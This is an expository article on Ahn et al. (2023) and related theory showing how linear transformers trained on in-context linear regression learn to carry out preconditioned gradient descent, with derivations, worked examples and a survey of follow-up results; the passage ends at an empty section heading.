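# Ahn et al. (2023): linear transformers and preconditioned gradient descent in context

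## What did the paper ask, and how can a transformer layer take a gradient step?

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to carry out a new task after a few examples of it in the prompt. The model's weights, the numbers that training sets, don't change. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with translation. A prompt pairs "maison" with "house" and "chat" with "cat" and then stops at "chien", and the model completes it with "dog". It is far from obvious how the network uses the example pairs to compute the right answer for a new case.

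One proposal is that the network runs a learning algorithm on the examples, specifically gradient descent, the procedure normally used to train networks. In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) asked whether a transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, learns such an algorithm when trained on many random problems. To get proofs, they studied a simplified transformer on a very simple kind of task. The question also matters to people who study mesa-optimization, in which a trained model itself runs an optimization process with its own objective.

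### The test problem

The task is linear regression, in a format that Garg and colleagues introduced. A random vector w*, which has d entries and is hidden from the model, determines the labels. Each of n random input vectors x has the label y = ⟨w*, x⟩, the inner product of w* and x. The prompt consists of the n pairs (x, y) followed by one more input, the query, without its label. The model has to predict that label.

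Every prompt uses a new w*, so the model cannot store the answer in its weights and has to infer it from the pairs. Because the labels contain no noise, ordinary least squares recovers w* exactly once the prompt includes d linearly independent inputs.

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, point out that ordinary least squares is an "in-context learner" by this definition, because it takes in a dataset and returns a prediction. The transformer differs because its algorithm is learned in training, as the solution to an optimization problem over random prompts.

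### What the 2022 papers had shown

Garg and colleagues trained a transformer of the GPT-2 family (12 layers, 9.5 million parameters) from scratch on such prompts, with d = 20. On linear functions it had not seen in training, its error fell about as fast as that of least squares, the best possible method here, as the prompt included more examples. With 20 examples, least squares reaches zero error, while the transformer's normalized squared error was 0.02. With 40 examples, the transformer's error was 0.0006. Memorization cannot explain these results, because training used 32 million random weight vectors, and even the best match among them would leave an error of about 0.2.

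That showed how well the model predicts, but not how it does so. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) hand-constructed weights that let a transformer perform one gradient step on one example, using a fixed number of layers and a hidden size proportional to d. They also compared the predictions of trained models with those of textbook methods, and the best match changed with depth. One-layer models came closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the fit was still poor. Models with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, and models with eight or more layers matched ordinary least squares.

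In December 2022, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues gave a simpler construction in which a single attention layer without the usual softmax performs a gradient step on the whole prompt. They also trained such models and found that the deeper ones learned an improved variant of gradient descent, which they named GD++.

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledged that their bounds concern what a transformer can implement, "though not necessarily learn". Experiments suggested that training does find such weights, but they covered only the sizes and data tested, and two different algorithms can make nearly the same predictions. General theory doesn't help much either, because the training loss is non-convex in the weights. It may have many local minima, and nothing guarantees in advance that the global minimum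 corresponds to a recognizable algorithm.

This is the gap that Ahn and colleagues went after. Their method is to study the landscape of the loss: where its lowest points and its flat points lie, and which algorithm a transformer with those weights carries out. (Whether training actually travels to those points is a further question, which a map of the landscape does not settle.)

### A transformer without softmax

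A transformer takes its input as a list of vectors called tokens. Ahn and colleagues put each example into one token, with x on top and y underneath. The tokens for the n examples and the query, placed side by side, form a matrix Z with d + 1 rows and n + 1 columns. The bottom right entry, where the query's label belongs, is zero.

This layout saves the network a step by putting each x and its y in the same token. Garg and colleagues and Akyürek and colleagues gave x and y separate tokens, so a layer had to bring the two together before the network could multiply them.

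Self-attention is the operation by which tokens influence each other. An ordinary attention layer computes a score for every pair of tokens, passes the scores through softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one, and adds up the tokens with those weights. Linear self-attention skips the softmax and uses the raw scores:

Attn(Z) = P Z M (Zᵀ Q Z)

The factor Zᵀ Q Z is the table of scores, one for each pair of tokens. M is the mask, an identity matrix whose last diagonal entry is zero. It removes the query from the senders, so the placeholder zero in the query's label slot cannot affect any other token. P determines what each token sends. Training adjusts P and Q, which are square matrices with d + 1 rows (in the usual vocabulary P is the value matrix, and Q merges the key and query matrices). The layer then adds the outcome to its own input:

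Zₖ₊₁ = Zₖ + (1/n) Attn(Zₖ)

The factor 1/n is there for convenience, since P or Q could absorb it. A stack of L such layers, with no feed-forward layers in between, is a linear transformer. Its prediction is the bottom right entry of the final matrix with the sign flipped, a convention that Ahn and colleagues took over from von Oswald and colleagues. Training minimizes the in-context loss, the average over random prompts of

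(prediction − ⟨w*, xₙ₊₁⟩)²

where xₙ₊₁ is the query. A reader who checks the original will find a plus sign in this formula. The plus is correct for the raw entry, before the flip.

Dropping softmax barely hurts performance on this task. Von Oswald and colleagues found that one linear attention head does at least as well on linear regression as softmax attention with two heads, as cited in *Context Collapse*, Ott's (2025) master's thesis at TU Munich.

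### Gradient descent and preconditioning

Suppose w is the current guess at w*. Its misfit on the prompt is the least-squares loss

R(w) = (1/2n) Σᵢ (⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − yᵢ)²

The gradient ∇R(w) is the direction in which this loss rises fastest. Gradient descent moves the guess a little way in the opposite direction, replacing w with w − η∇R(w), and repeats. The number η is the step size. For linear regression the gradient has a simple form:

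∇R(w) = S(w − w*), where S = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ

The d × d matrix S measures how much the prompt's inputs vary in each direction. One gradient step multiplies the error w − w* by I − ηS.

A single step size works poorly when the inputs vary much more in one direction than in another. Suppose S is diagonal with entries 1 and 1/16. With η = 1, the first step removes all the error in the first direction, but each step removes only a sixteenth of the remaining error in the second, so more than half of it is left after ten steps. η cannot be made much larger, because above 2 the error in the first direction grows at every step.

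Preconditioned gradient descent replaces the number η with a matrix A, the preconditioner, so that the new guess is w − A∇R(w). In the example, a diagonal A with entries 1 and 16 removes both errors in one step. In general, A = S⁻¹ (when S has an inverse) reaches the solution in one step, which is Newton's method for this problem. But S depends on the prompt, and a transformer's weights are fixed before the prompt arrives, so a preconditioner stored in the weights can reflect only what prompts are like on average.

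### One layer, one step

Let P be zero except for a 1 in its bottom right corner, and let Q be zero except for a d × d block −A in its upper left corner. For d = 5, this reduces the number of free parameters in a layer from 72 to 25. Lemma 1 of the paper states that each layer with such weights performs exactly one step of preconditioned gradient descent on R, with the first step starting from w = 0.

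The derivation needs only the definitions. Because P keeps nothing but the bottom row, tokens send only their labels, and the inputs x pass through every layer unchanged. Because Q has only its upper left block, the score between tokens i and j is −xᵢᵀAxⱼ, in which the labels play no part. Write tⱼ for the current content of the label slot of token j. The layer then changes every slot, the query's included, according to

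tⱼ ← tⱼ − (1/n) Σᵢ tᵢ xᵢᵀAxⱼ

where the sum runs over the n examples and leaves out the query, thanks to the mask.

Now suppose that at some layer each slot holds its original entry minus ⟨w, xⱼ⟩, with the same vector w for all tokens. At the input this is true with w = 0. For the examples it means tᵢ = ⟨w* − w, xᵢ⟩, which is the part of the label that the guess w fails to explain. The average of tᵢxᵢ over the examples is then S(w* − w), and that is exactly −∇R(w). Putting this into the update gives

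tⱼ ← tⱼ + ∇R(w)ᵀAxⱼ

So each slot still holds its original entry minus an inner product with xⱼ, but the vector in that inner product is now w − Aᵀ∇R(w), which is w after one preconditioned gradient step. The query's slot began at zero, so at the end it holds −⟨w, xₙ₊₁⟩. Flipping the sign gives the prediction that gradient descent would make.

The layers subtract from the labels whatever the guess already explains, and the network never stores w itself. This has the same effect as moving the guess towards the labels, because least squares depends only on the differences between predictions and labels. Akyürek and colleagues' construction instead writes w into the hidden state. They also trained small auxiliary networks to read quantities off the hidden states of full transformers with softmax, and could recover the least-squares weight vector from the later layers. That is some reason not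 to assume that an ordinary transformer works by editing the labels, even where its predictions resemble those of gradient descent.

Garg and colleagues compared their transformer with simple methods, including one that estimates w* by averaging yᵢxᵢ over the examples. This average is a single gradient step from zero with A = I, so by the lemma a one-layer linear transformer can reproduce it exactly. The averaging method did far worse than their trained model. If gradient descent is to explain performance like theirs, it must use more steps, better preconditioners, or both.

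### A missing transpose

The derivation gives Aᵀ, but Ahn and colleagues state the lemma with A. Ott, whose thesis supervisor Suvrit Sra is one of the paper's four authors, noticed the missing transpose, found that several later papers had copied the error, and gave a shorter proof of the corrected lemma. The error occurs when the original proof moves from matrices to single entries and writes xⱼᵀAxᵢ instead of xᵢᵀAxⱼ. The two expressions are equal whenever A is symmetric. The preconditioners that Ahn and colleagues single out in their theorems are all symmetric, so the error does not affect those results. The transpose matters when A has a part that rotates the gradient as well as stretching it.

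### An example with one dimension

Suppose d = 1 and the prompt has two examples, x = 1 and x = 2. Let w* = 3, so the labels are 3 and 6. Both layers of a two-layer model have A = 0.5, and the query is x = 4, whose true label is 12.

Here S is just the average of the squared inputs, (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. At w = 0 the gradient is 2.5 × (0 − 3) = −7.5, and the first layer moves the guess to 0.5 × 7.5 = 3.75. That is too far. The gradient is now 2.5 × 0.75 = 1.875, and the second layer brings the guess back to 2.8125. None of these guesses appears in the network, whose actual contents are in the third and fourth columns:

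| Layers completed | Implied guess w | Label slots of the examples | Label slot of the query | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 and 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.75 and −1.5 | −15 | 15 |
| 2 | 2.8125 | 0.1875 and 0.375 | −11.25 | 11.25 |

Each layer multiplies the error by 1 − 0.5 × 2.5 = −0.25, so the guess overshoots and then falls slightly short. With A = 0.4, the factor would be zero and one layer would remove the error entirely. With A above 0.8, every layer would make the error larger. But the best A depends on the prompt's inputs. If both inputs were 1, S would be 1, and a layer with A = 0.4 would leave 60 percent of the error.

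With several dimensions and layers, layer k multiplies the error by I − AₖᵀS, and Ott shows that the in-context loss is exactly the average squared prediction error that remains after all L steps. For weights of this form, training a linear transformer therefore means finding the one sequence of preconditioners that works best on average across all prompts. The lemma assumes this form, so training with all the entries of P and Q free could in principle lead to a different solution.

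## What does the best single layer compute, and why is it optimal?

A single layer with weights of the form in Lemma 1 takes one preconditioned gradient step from zero. Lemma 1 does not establish which preconditioner is best or whether weights of another form would predict better. Ahn and colleagues answer both questions in Theorem 1.

The theorem assumes that the inputs x come from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, that w* comes from a Gaussian with mean zero and identity covariance, and that the labels contain no noise. All the entries of P and Q are free. Even so, the in-context loss has a global minimizer of the Lemma 1 form. Its preconditioner A has the same eigenvectors as Σ, and in the direction where the inputs have variance λᵢ (an eigenvalue of Σ) it multiplies the gradient by

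aᵢ = 1 / ( ((n+1)/n) λᵢ + (1/n) tr(Σ) )

where tr(Σ) is the sum of all the eigenvalues. For very long prompts this tends to 1/λᵢ, so A tends to Σ⁻¹ and the layer takes what is, on average, a Newton step. For short prompts the multiplier is smaller.

### Why short prompts call for a smaller step

One step from zero produces the guess A S w*, where S again measures how the prompt's inputs vary. On average S equals Σ, so the i-th entry of S w* is on average λᵢ times the true weight, and dividing by λᵢ would recover that weight. But in a prompt of 20 examples the inputs are never exactly uncorrelated. S has off-diagonal entries, and through them the other components of w* leak into direction i. The mean square of the i-th entry of S w* works out as

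λᵢ² + (1/n)(λᵢ² + λᵢ tr(Σ))

Here λᵢ² is the signal, and the terms divided by n are sampling error. The multiplier that best recovers the true weight is the covariance between that entry and the weight, λᵢ, divided by this mean square. This equals aᵢ. So a short prompt acts like noisy data even though its labels are noiseless, and shrinking the estimate is optimal. Ahn et al. describe the trace term as a regularizer whose strength adapts to the sample size.

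Low-variance directions are affected most, because their signal is small and the leakage depends on the variance in all directions. The table uses five dimensions with eigenvalues 1, 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, as in Ahn and colleagues' experiments on deeper models. Its last three columns give the loss that each direction contributes at n = 20.

| Eigenvalue | Σ⁻¹ | Best A, n = 20 | Best A, n = 2000 | Loss, direction ignored | Loss with Σ⁻¹ | Loss with best A |
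|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (each of three) | 1 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.216 | 0.177 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2.34 | 3.97 | 0.25 | 0.178 | 0.104 |
| 0.0625 | 16 | 4.32 | 15.6 | 0.0625 | 0.169 | 0.046 |

In the weakest direction, using Σ⁻¹ gives a higher loss than ignoring the direction. Summed over all five directions, the loss is 0.68 with the best A, 0.99 with Σ⁻¹, and 3.31 for a model that always predicts zero.

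How much each direction shrinks also depends on the distribution of w*. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) gives w* the covariance Σ⁻¹, as Ahn et al. do for deeper models. Every direction then contributes equally to the labels, and the best preconditioner is a scalar multiple of Σ⁻¹.

### How the proof gets around non-convexity

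The loss is non-convex even for one layer, because P and Q multiply each other. The proof solves the problem exactly anyway.

Start with what the prediction depends on. Write z for a token, that is, an input x with its label y underneath, and let G be the average of zzᵀ over the n examples. The label slot of the query then ends up holding

bᵀ G (q₁x₁ + … + q_d x_d)

where b is the last row of P, qⱼ is the j-th column of Q and x₁, …, x_d are the coordinates of the query. Nothing else in P or Q matters. For d = 5 that leaves 36 of the layer's 72 parameters.

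Next, choose coordinates in which Σ is diagonal. The query's coordinates are then uncorrelated with each other and independent of the examples, so the cross terms in the squared error average out and the loss splits into d pieces:

Σⱼ λⱼ E[(bᵀ G qⱼ + w*ⱼ)²]

(The plus sign appears because the sign flip comes only at the end.) In each piece, the layer estimates one coordinate of w* from the entries of G, but the pieces are not independent problems because they all share b.

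The number bᵀGqⱼ is a weighted sum of the entries of G, and the weights form the matrix Xⱼ = bqⱼᵀ. The main trick is to let Xⱼ be any matrix, not just a product of two vectors. Each piece is then an ordinary least-squares problem, convex in Xⱼ, so any point where the gradient vanishes is a global minimum.

We can find that point by symmetry. G contains averages of products of inputs, of y², and of y times each input coordinate. Replacing w* by −w* flips the sign of w*ⱼ and of y but leaves the products of inputs and y² unchanged, so those entries are uncorrelated with w*ⱼ. Among the remaining entries, only the average of y·xⱼ correlates with w*ⱼ. The best Xⱼ therefore has a single non-zero entry, −aⱼ, in the last row and column j.

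Dropping the product constraint could only have lowered the minimum, so in general this argument would yield just a lower bound on the loss. The d solutions might have required d different vectors b. They don't: all of them use only the last row, so b = (0, …, 0, 1) serves every piece at once, with qⱼ equal to −aⱼ in position j and zero elsewhere. One layer attains the lower bound, and these are precisely the weights of Lemma 1. (The proof calls each best Xⱼ unique. Strictly it is not, because G is symmetric and transposing Xⱼ changes nothing, but the theorem needs only existence.)

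Mahankali and colleagues independently reached a closely related result for isotropic inputs and noisy labels. They show that the loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's implied weight vector and the result of one gradient step. This gives a slightly stronger conclusion, since every global minimizer must make the same predictions as that step, whatever its weights are.

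They also replaced the linear labels with labels generated by a random nonlinear function, such as a neural network with random Gaussian weights. The best layer still takes one gradient step on the linear regression loss, possibly with a different step size. Gradient descent is therefore optimal partly because of what one layer of linear attention can express.

### Optimal for the layer, not for the task

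For isotropic data the preconditioner reduces to a step size of n/(n + d + 1), and the loss that remains is

d(d + 1)/(n + d + 1)

With d = 5 and n = 20, the best single layer has a step size of 0.77 and a loss of 1.15, about three quarters less than the loss of 5 from always predicting zero. Exact least squares has zero loss.

The gap between the best linear layer and the 12-layer transformer of Garg and colleagues is larger. With d = 20, the linear layer's error would be 0.51 after 20 examples and 0.34 after 40, where 1 is the error from always predicting zero. The transformer's error was close to zero at both lengths.

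Mahankali and colleagues explain why one layer cannot do better. With noisy labels, the best possible predictor is ridge regression, which requires inverting a matrix built from the prompt's inputs. A single layer of linear attention cannot compute that inverse because its output is only a low-degree polynomial in those inputs.

The layer also keeps the preconditioner it learned in training, which may be wrong for new prompts. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* shows that if training prompts have N examples and test prompts have M, the error is at most of order 1/M + 1/N², so longer test prompts help only up to a point. In the isotropic example, if a layer were trained on prompts of 20 examples and then given an unlimited number, its estimate would still converge to 77 percent of w*, with a loss of 0.27.

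A change in the inputs causes larger errors. If the example inputs in a long test prompt are twice as large as in training, the predictions are about four times too large, whereas least squares would not be affected. Training on varied inputs does not fix this, because the layer has to use a single stored matrix for all input covariances, and it fits none of them well. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett drew a new diagonal covariance for each prompt, with entries from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The best layer's average prediction then approaches one third of the correct label as the number of examples in both training and test prompts grows without limit.

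### Does training reach the minimum?

Theorem 1 does not show whether training reaches the optimum. For example, the gradient is zero when all weights are zero, so training that started there would never change them.

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett studied training a single layer with gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the loss averaged over all possible prompts. They showed that from a suitable starting point, gradient flow converges to a global minimum with the same preconditioner as in Theorem 1.

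For a starting point to be suitable, P must be zero except for its bottom right corner, and Q must be zero except for its upper left d × d block, which must be positive semidefinite. The overall scale must also be small enough (below about 0.83 for isotropic data with d = 5 and N = 20). The weights therefore have the zero pattern of Lemma 1 from the beginning, so the theorem does not show that training would produce it. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett left other starting points to future work.

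Mainali and Teixeira (2025) give some evidence on this point in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*. In their simulations, weights outside the pattern shrank towards zero when they started small. Their main result is a formula for the whole course of training in a variant of the problem where labels are vectors and the directions decouple. In each eigendirection, the multiplier follows a logistic curve that stays near zero at first, rises quickly and levels off at the aᵢ of Theorem 1.

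This takes time proportional to 1/λᵢ², apart from a logarithmic factor, so the direction with eigenvalue 0.0625 needs roughly 256 times as long as a direction with eigenvalue 1. Learning the slower direction accounts for less than 1 percent of the total improvement in loss in the example above, so a training curve could look flat long before the preconditioner is right.

The choice of parameters also affects how training proceeds. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (Goel, Soltanolkotabi and Bartlett, 2026) cites work by Yedi Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which keeping the key and query matrices separate, instead of merging them into Q, markedly changed the learning trajectory.

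### Putting a nonlinearity back

In Theorem 5, Ahn and colleagues study a layer closer to ordinary attention. It applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to every attention score. If the data are isotropic and the last row of Q is fixed at zero, the best weights again have the Lemma 1 form, with A a multiple of the identity. The multiple is 2n/(n + 2d + 3). For d = 5 and n = 20, this is 1.21, compared with 0.77 for the linear layer.

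The weights look the same, but the computation is not quite gradient descent. With these signs, ReLU keeps only the examples whose inputs have a negative inner product with the query, about half of them, and the larger multiplier compensates for the missing half. Using fewer examples leaves a higher loss. The formulas in the proof imply that it is d(2d + 3)/(n + 2d + 3), which is 1.97 here, compared with 1.15 for linear attention.

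A second attention head in parallel would remove this handicap, because any score s equals ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s). *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that one-layer softmax models find nearly the same solution when trained from random starting weights on noisy regression problems with d = 5 and 40 examples.

With a single head, the model learned a kernel regressor that predicts a scaled average of the labels, weighted towards examples that resemble the query. With two heads, one head gave more weight to inputs similar to the query and the other to dissimilar ones, and the model subtracted one result from the other. When the attention scores are small, softmax is approximately a constant plus a linear term. The subtraction cancels the constants and leaves approximately one gradient step, computed after subtracting the average input.

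The learned values support this. The heads scaled their scores by about ±0.13 and their outputs by about ±3.5, which corresponds to a step size of 2 × 0.13 × 3.5 = 0.91. Theorem 1 gives 40/46 = 0.87 for linear attention without label noise. Models with more than two heads learned nearly the same predictor. Softmax had one advantage over linear attention, which was that it carried over to longer prompts without an explicit factor of 1/n because its weights always sum to one.

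Convergence proofs for softmax are more recent and cover less of this problem. Goel and colleagues prove fast convergence for a softmax network whose layers all train together, but they use a specially designed optimizer, and the network learns one fixed linear map instead of a new one from each prompt. For in-context regression with a single softmax layer, they cite Boursier and Boyer (2026), who bound the error from training on finitely many samples.

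### When the tasks have something in common

All the results so far on linear labels assume that w* averages to zero across prompts, so nothing is known about a task before the first example. Real tasks often have something in common, so Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024) gave w* a non-zero mean β* in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block*. A sensible learner would start from β* and use the examples to correct it. After one gradient step, it predicts ⟨β*, x⟩ for the query x, plus a correction computed from the examples.

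A layer of linear attention can compute the correction but not the starting value. Everything it adds to the query's label slot is a sum over the examples, and the slot itself begins at zero. It can imitate ⟨β*, x⟩ only roughly, by way of the prompt's inputs. Zhang and colleagues prove that its best loss exceeds that of a block with an added linear feed-forward layer by at least

(2 / (3(n + 1))) β*ᵀ Σ β*

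The shortfall grows with the square of the mean and shrinks as prompts get longer. A similar pattern appeared in six-layer GPT-2 models trained with d = 20 and 40 examples. When every coordinate of the mean was 10, the loss was 0.013 with feed-forward layers and 8.871 without them. With a mean of zero, the losses were 0.003 and 0.024, respectively.

Adding attention heads does not solve the problem. Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent*, prove that increasing the number of linear heads from d + 1 to d + 2 brings no gain. In their experiments with d = 10, the loss fell as they added heads, but it levelled off at 11 heads and stayed above the loss from one gradient step from the mean.

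One of their theorems makes the stronger claim that, with unlimited examples and a non-zero mean, the loss has only trivial stationary points. This cannot be right as stated, because with unlimited isotropic examples S is the identity, so one step from zero with A = I predicts every label exactly, whatever the mean is. The loss and its gradient are both zero there. The gap exists only for finite prompts, and Zhang and colleagues note that it is at most of order 1/n.

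A learned starting guess repairs the shortfall. In the block that Zhang and colleagues studied, the feed-forward layer provides this guess, and every optimal block amounts to a single preconditioned gradient step from a learned starting vector. Xie and colleagues add only one trainable vector, v. They leave the attention layer unchanged and fill the query's label slot with ⟨v, x⟩ instead of zero. In their experiments, this matched one gradient step from the mean. They conjecture that the corresponding weights are globally optimal.

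## What is proved about several layers?

Ahn and colleagues solve the training problem exactly for one layer, but they prove less for several layers, and the guarantees weaken as the models become more general. In the table below, a critical point is a setting of the weights where the gradient of the loss is zero. It may be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle (a point from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others).

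| | Layers | Weights that training may change | Data | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 2 | 2 | a symmetric A in each layer | isotropic inputs and w* | some global minimizer has diagonal preconditioners |
| Theorem 3 | any number | any A in each layer | inputs with covariance Σ, w* with covariance Σ⁻¹ | near-critical points exist where every A is a multiple of Σ⁻¹ |
| Theorem 4 | any number | A and a further block B in each layer | as in Theorem 3 | the same, with every B a multiple of the identity |

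All other entries of P and Q stay fixed at their values in Lemma 1. Every model covered by Theorems 2 and 3 therefore runs preconditioned gradient descent however it is trained, and the theorems are only about which preconditioners are good.

Multiple layers are hard to analyze because each layer multiplies the remaining error by its own factor I − AᵀS, so with L layers the loss is a polynomial of degree 2L in the weights. The loss is convex in any one preconditioner when the others are fixed, but not in all of them together.

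### Two layers

The proof of Theorem 2 relies on two symmetries of isotropic Gaussian data. Rotating the coordinates does not change the distribution of prompts, so we can choose coordinates in which the first preconditioner is diagonal. The proof needs symmetric matrices for this step. Flipping the signs of some coordinates does not change the distribution either. A flip does not change the first preconditioner, but it reverses the signs of some off-diagonal entries of the second. Averaging the second preconditioner over all possible flips removes its off-diagonal entries, and because the loss is convex in that matrix, the average has a loss no higher than the original's.

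The resulting algorithm is gradient descent with a separate step size for each coordinate. The theorem does not prove that these step sizes are equal when the data is isotropic, though one would expect them to be. It also does not rule out that asymmetric preconditioners would do better.

Suppose the preconditioners are multiples of the identity, with d = 5 and n = 20 as before. The best step sizes are then 1.25 and 0.52, in either order, and the loss is 0.36, compared with 1.15 for one layer. In a direction where S has eigenvalue λ, the two steps multiply the error by (1 − 1.25λ)(1 − 0.52λ), which is zero at λ = 0.80 and λ = 1.94. The eigenvalues of S average 1 but vary a lot in a prompt of 20 examples, and each layer reduces the error most in a different part of their range.

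### Any number of layers

Theorem 3 allows any input covariance Σ, but it assumes that w* has covariance Σ⁻¹. Ahn and colleagues motivate this assumption by supposing that the inputs and weights are originally isotropic, and that a fixed matrix multiplies the inputs before the model receives them. Multiplying each input by Σ^(−1/2) and w* by Σ^(1/2) makes both isotropic again and leaves the labels unchanged. The preconditioner A becomes Σ^(1/2)AΣ^(1/2), so a multiple of Σ⁻¹ becomes a multiple of the identity.

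This choice of w* also removes the uneven shrinkage of Theorem 1, because larger weights exactly compensate for smaller inputs. The remaining shrinkage is the same in all directions, and the scalar in front of Σ⁻¹ accounts for it.

The proof averages over rotations. In the undistorted coordinates, suppose every preconditioner is a multiple of the identity, and add a small matrix R to one of them. Rotating the data changes neither the distribution of prompts nor the multiples of the identity. Adding R therefore changes the loss at the same rate as adding UᵀRU, for any rotation U. This rate is linear in R, so it is also the rate for the average of UᵀRU over all rotations, and that average is a multiple of the identity.

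To first order, then, leaving the set of multiples of the identity lowers the loss no faster than moving within it. The direction of steepest descent lies within the set, so a path that starts there and follows this direction stays in the set. Because the loss cannot fall below zero, the path must eventually reach points where the gradient is arbitrarily small.

For Theorem 3, the gradient does reach exactly zero, although Ahn and colleagues caution that it might never do so. Within the set, the loss depends only on the L step sizes and grows without limit as any of them does, so it has a minimum. By the averaging argument, the gradient at that minimum is zero in every direction the theorem allows.

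Such critical points need not be optimal. In the two-layer example, giving both layers the step size 0.74 also produces a critical point where both preconditioners are multiples of the identity, but its loss is 0.50, well above 0.36. This point is a saddle, because the loss falls if one step size increases slightly and the other decreases slightly.

The paper shows that there can be several critical points. By Lemma 4 in its appendix, exchanging the preconditioners of two layers leaves the loss unchanged if every layer's preconditioner is a multiple of Σ⁻¹, because the factors can then be multiplied in any order. Three layers with three different step sizes thus have six arrangements with the same loss, so the lemma alone does not show that bad critical points exist. Ahn and colleagues leave the full set of critical points, and how far each is from optimal, to future work.

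### When layers transform the inputs

Before Theorem 4, the inputs x pass through the network unchanged. Theorem 4 makes the upper left d × d block of P, called B, trainable, so each layer can also change the inputs. With d = 5, 50 of a layer's 72 parameters are then trainable instead of 25. The same averaging argument, applied through all the layers, gives near-critical points where every A is a multiple of Σ⁻¹ and every B is a multiple of the identity.

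For isotropic data this is GD++, the variant of gradient descent that von Oswald and colleagues had found in trained models. Besides taking a gradient step, each layer multiplies all inputs, including the query, by I − cS, where c depends on the product of the two learned scalars. An eigenvalue λ of the prompt's covariance then becomes

λ(1 − cλ)²

With c = 0.3, eigenvalues of 0.5 and 1.5 become about 0.36 and 0.45, so their ratio drops from 3 to about 1.26. The best single step size rises from 1 to about 2.45, and the error left in each direction after one such step falls from half to 11 percent.

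Rewriting the inputs also lets the algorithm do more with the same number of layers. Three plain gradient steps multiply the error by a polynomial of degree 3 in S. Three GD++ layers reach degree 13, because each rewriting triples the degree of the next layer's covariance. Higher-order methods such as Newton's typically show this kind of fast growth.

The critical points in Theorem 3 are critical only while B is held at zero. If B is also trained, the loss generally has a nonzero gradient at those points, so training can reach a lower loss.

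### What the trained weights looked like

Ahn and colleagues checked Theorem 3 by training three-layer models with d = 5 and n = 20, where Σ had the same eigenvalues as in the single-layer table. They started from random Gaussian preconditioners and used the Adam optimizer on batches of 20,000 prompts. They averaged the results over five runs, each with a new random orientation of Σ.

To see which algorithm a model had learned, they measured how far a matrix M is from the nearest multiple of the identity, relative to the size of M:

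Dist(M, I) = min over α of ‖M − αI‖ / ‖M‖

Here ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The distance is zero for a multiple of the identity and never exceeds 1. For Σ^(1/2)AΣ^(1/2) it fell towards zero in all three layers, so the learned preconditioners approached multiples of Σ⁻¹. For A itself it stayed roughly constant, which rules out plain gradient descent. If A were exactly proportional to Σ⁻¹, its distance would be 0.78. The loss came close to zero and can't be negative, so no other solution could have a much lower loss.

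For Theorem 4, Ahn and colleagues trained A and B together with only 10 examples per prompt. The preconditioners again approached multiples of Σ⁻¹, and the B blocks of the first two layers approached multiples of the identity. The last layer's B block has no effect because no later layer uses the inputs it rewrites. The preconditioners grew from layer to layer. Ahn and colleagues attribute this to the better-conditioned inputs in later layers, where larger steps are safe, as in the example with step sizes 1 and 2.45.

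These experiments support the idea that training finds the solutions described in the theorems. They also suggest that those solutions are close to optimal, which the proofs do not show. But Ahn and colleagues trained the weights only within the restricted families, keeping the other entries fixed, so the experiments cannot show that a model with all its entries free would learn the same zeros.

### The same layer, several times

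Later work got further by simplifying the model. A looped transformer uses the same weights in every layer, so there is only one A to find. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, used the data of Theorem 3 and also freed the rest of the last row of P. They prove that these extra entries are zero at the global minimum, so the best looped model runs L steps of preconditioned gradient descent. Its preconditioner lies between (1 − c)Σ⁻¹ and (1 + c)Σ⁻¹, where

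c = 8 (8Ld²/√n)^(1/(2L))

They also prove that gradient flow brings the loss down to a small remainder when the inputs are isotropic. The proof shows that wherever the loss is above a floor, the squared gradient is at least 1/16 of the loss raised to the power (2L − 1)/L, so there are no critical points above the floor where training could stall. The saddle in the two-layer example does not stop training here. Leaving it requires giving the layers different step sizes, which a looped model can't do.

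The theorem on the global minimum requires 8Ld²/√n to be at most 2^(−2L), which for two dimensions and two loops means a prompt of at least 1,048,576 examples. At that length c is 4, which gives little information about A, and c drops below 1 only beyond about 69 billion examples. The accompanying bound on the loss shrinks like 1/√n, whereas a single layer already achieves a loss that shrinks like 1/n.

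Two other papers improve on this. *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency* (2024) shows that a looped linear transformer can implement multi-step gradient descent with a reasonable number of examples if the inputs are well-conditioned. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) gives a sharper bound on the loss, and by that bound looping does beat a single layer.

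In practice far fewer examples are enough. Gatmiry and colleagues trained looped models on isotropic inputs, and A came close to the identity even when the prompt had fewer examples than dimensions. A layer looped L times reached roughly the same loss as L separate layers. Models trained with two or five loops kept improving when run for more loops at test time, including on inputs with a different covariance. This is good evidence that they had learned a step worth repeating, not just a formula tuned to a fixed depth. However, if the inputs double in size, every extra loop increases the error.

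Looped models also learn iterative algorithms for classification. In *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026), models trained from scratch with d = 20 and 60 examples developed the weight structure needed for in-context logistic regression. Deeper models recovered the hidden vector more accurately.

### Why the best repeated step may rotate

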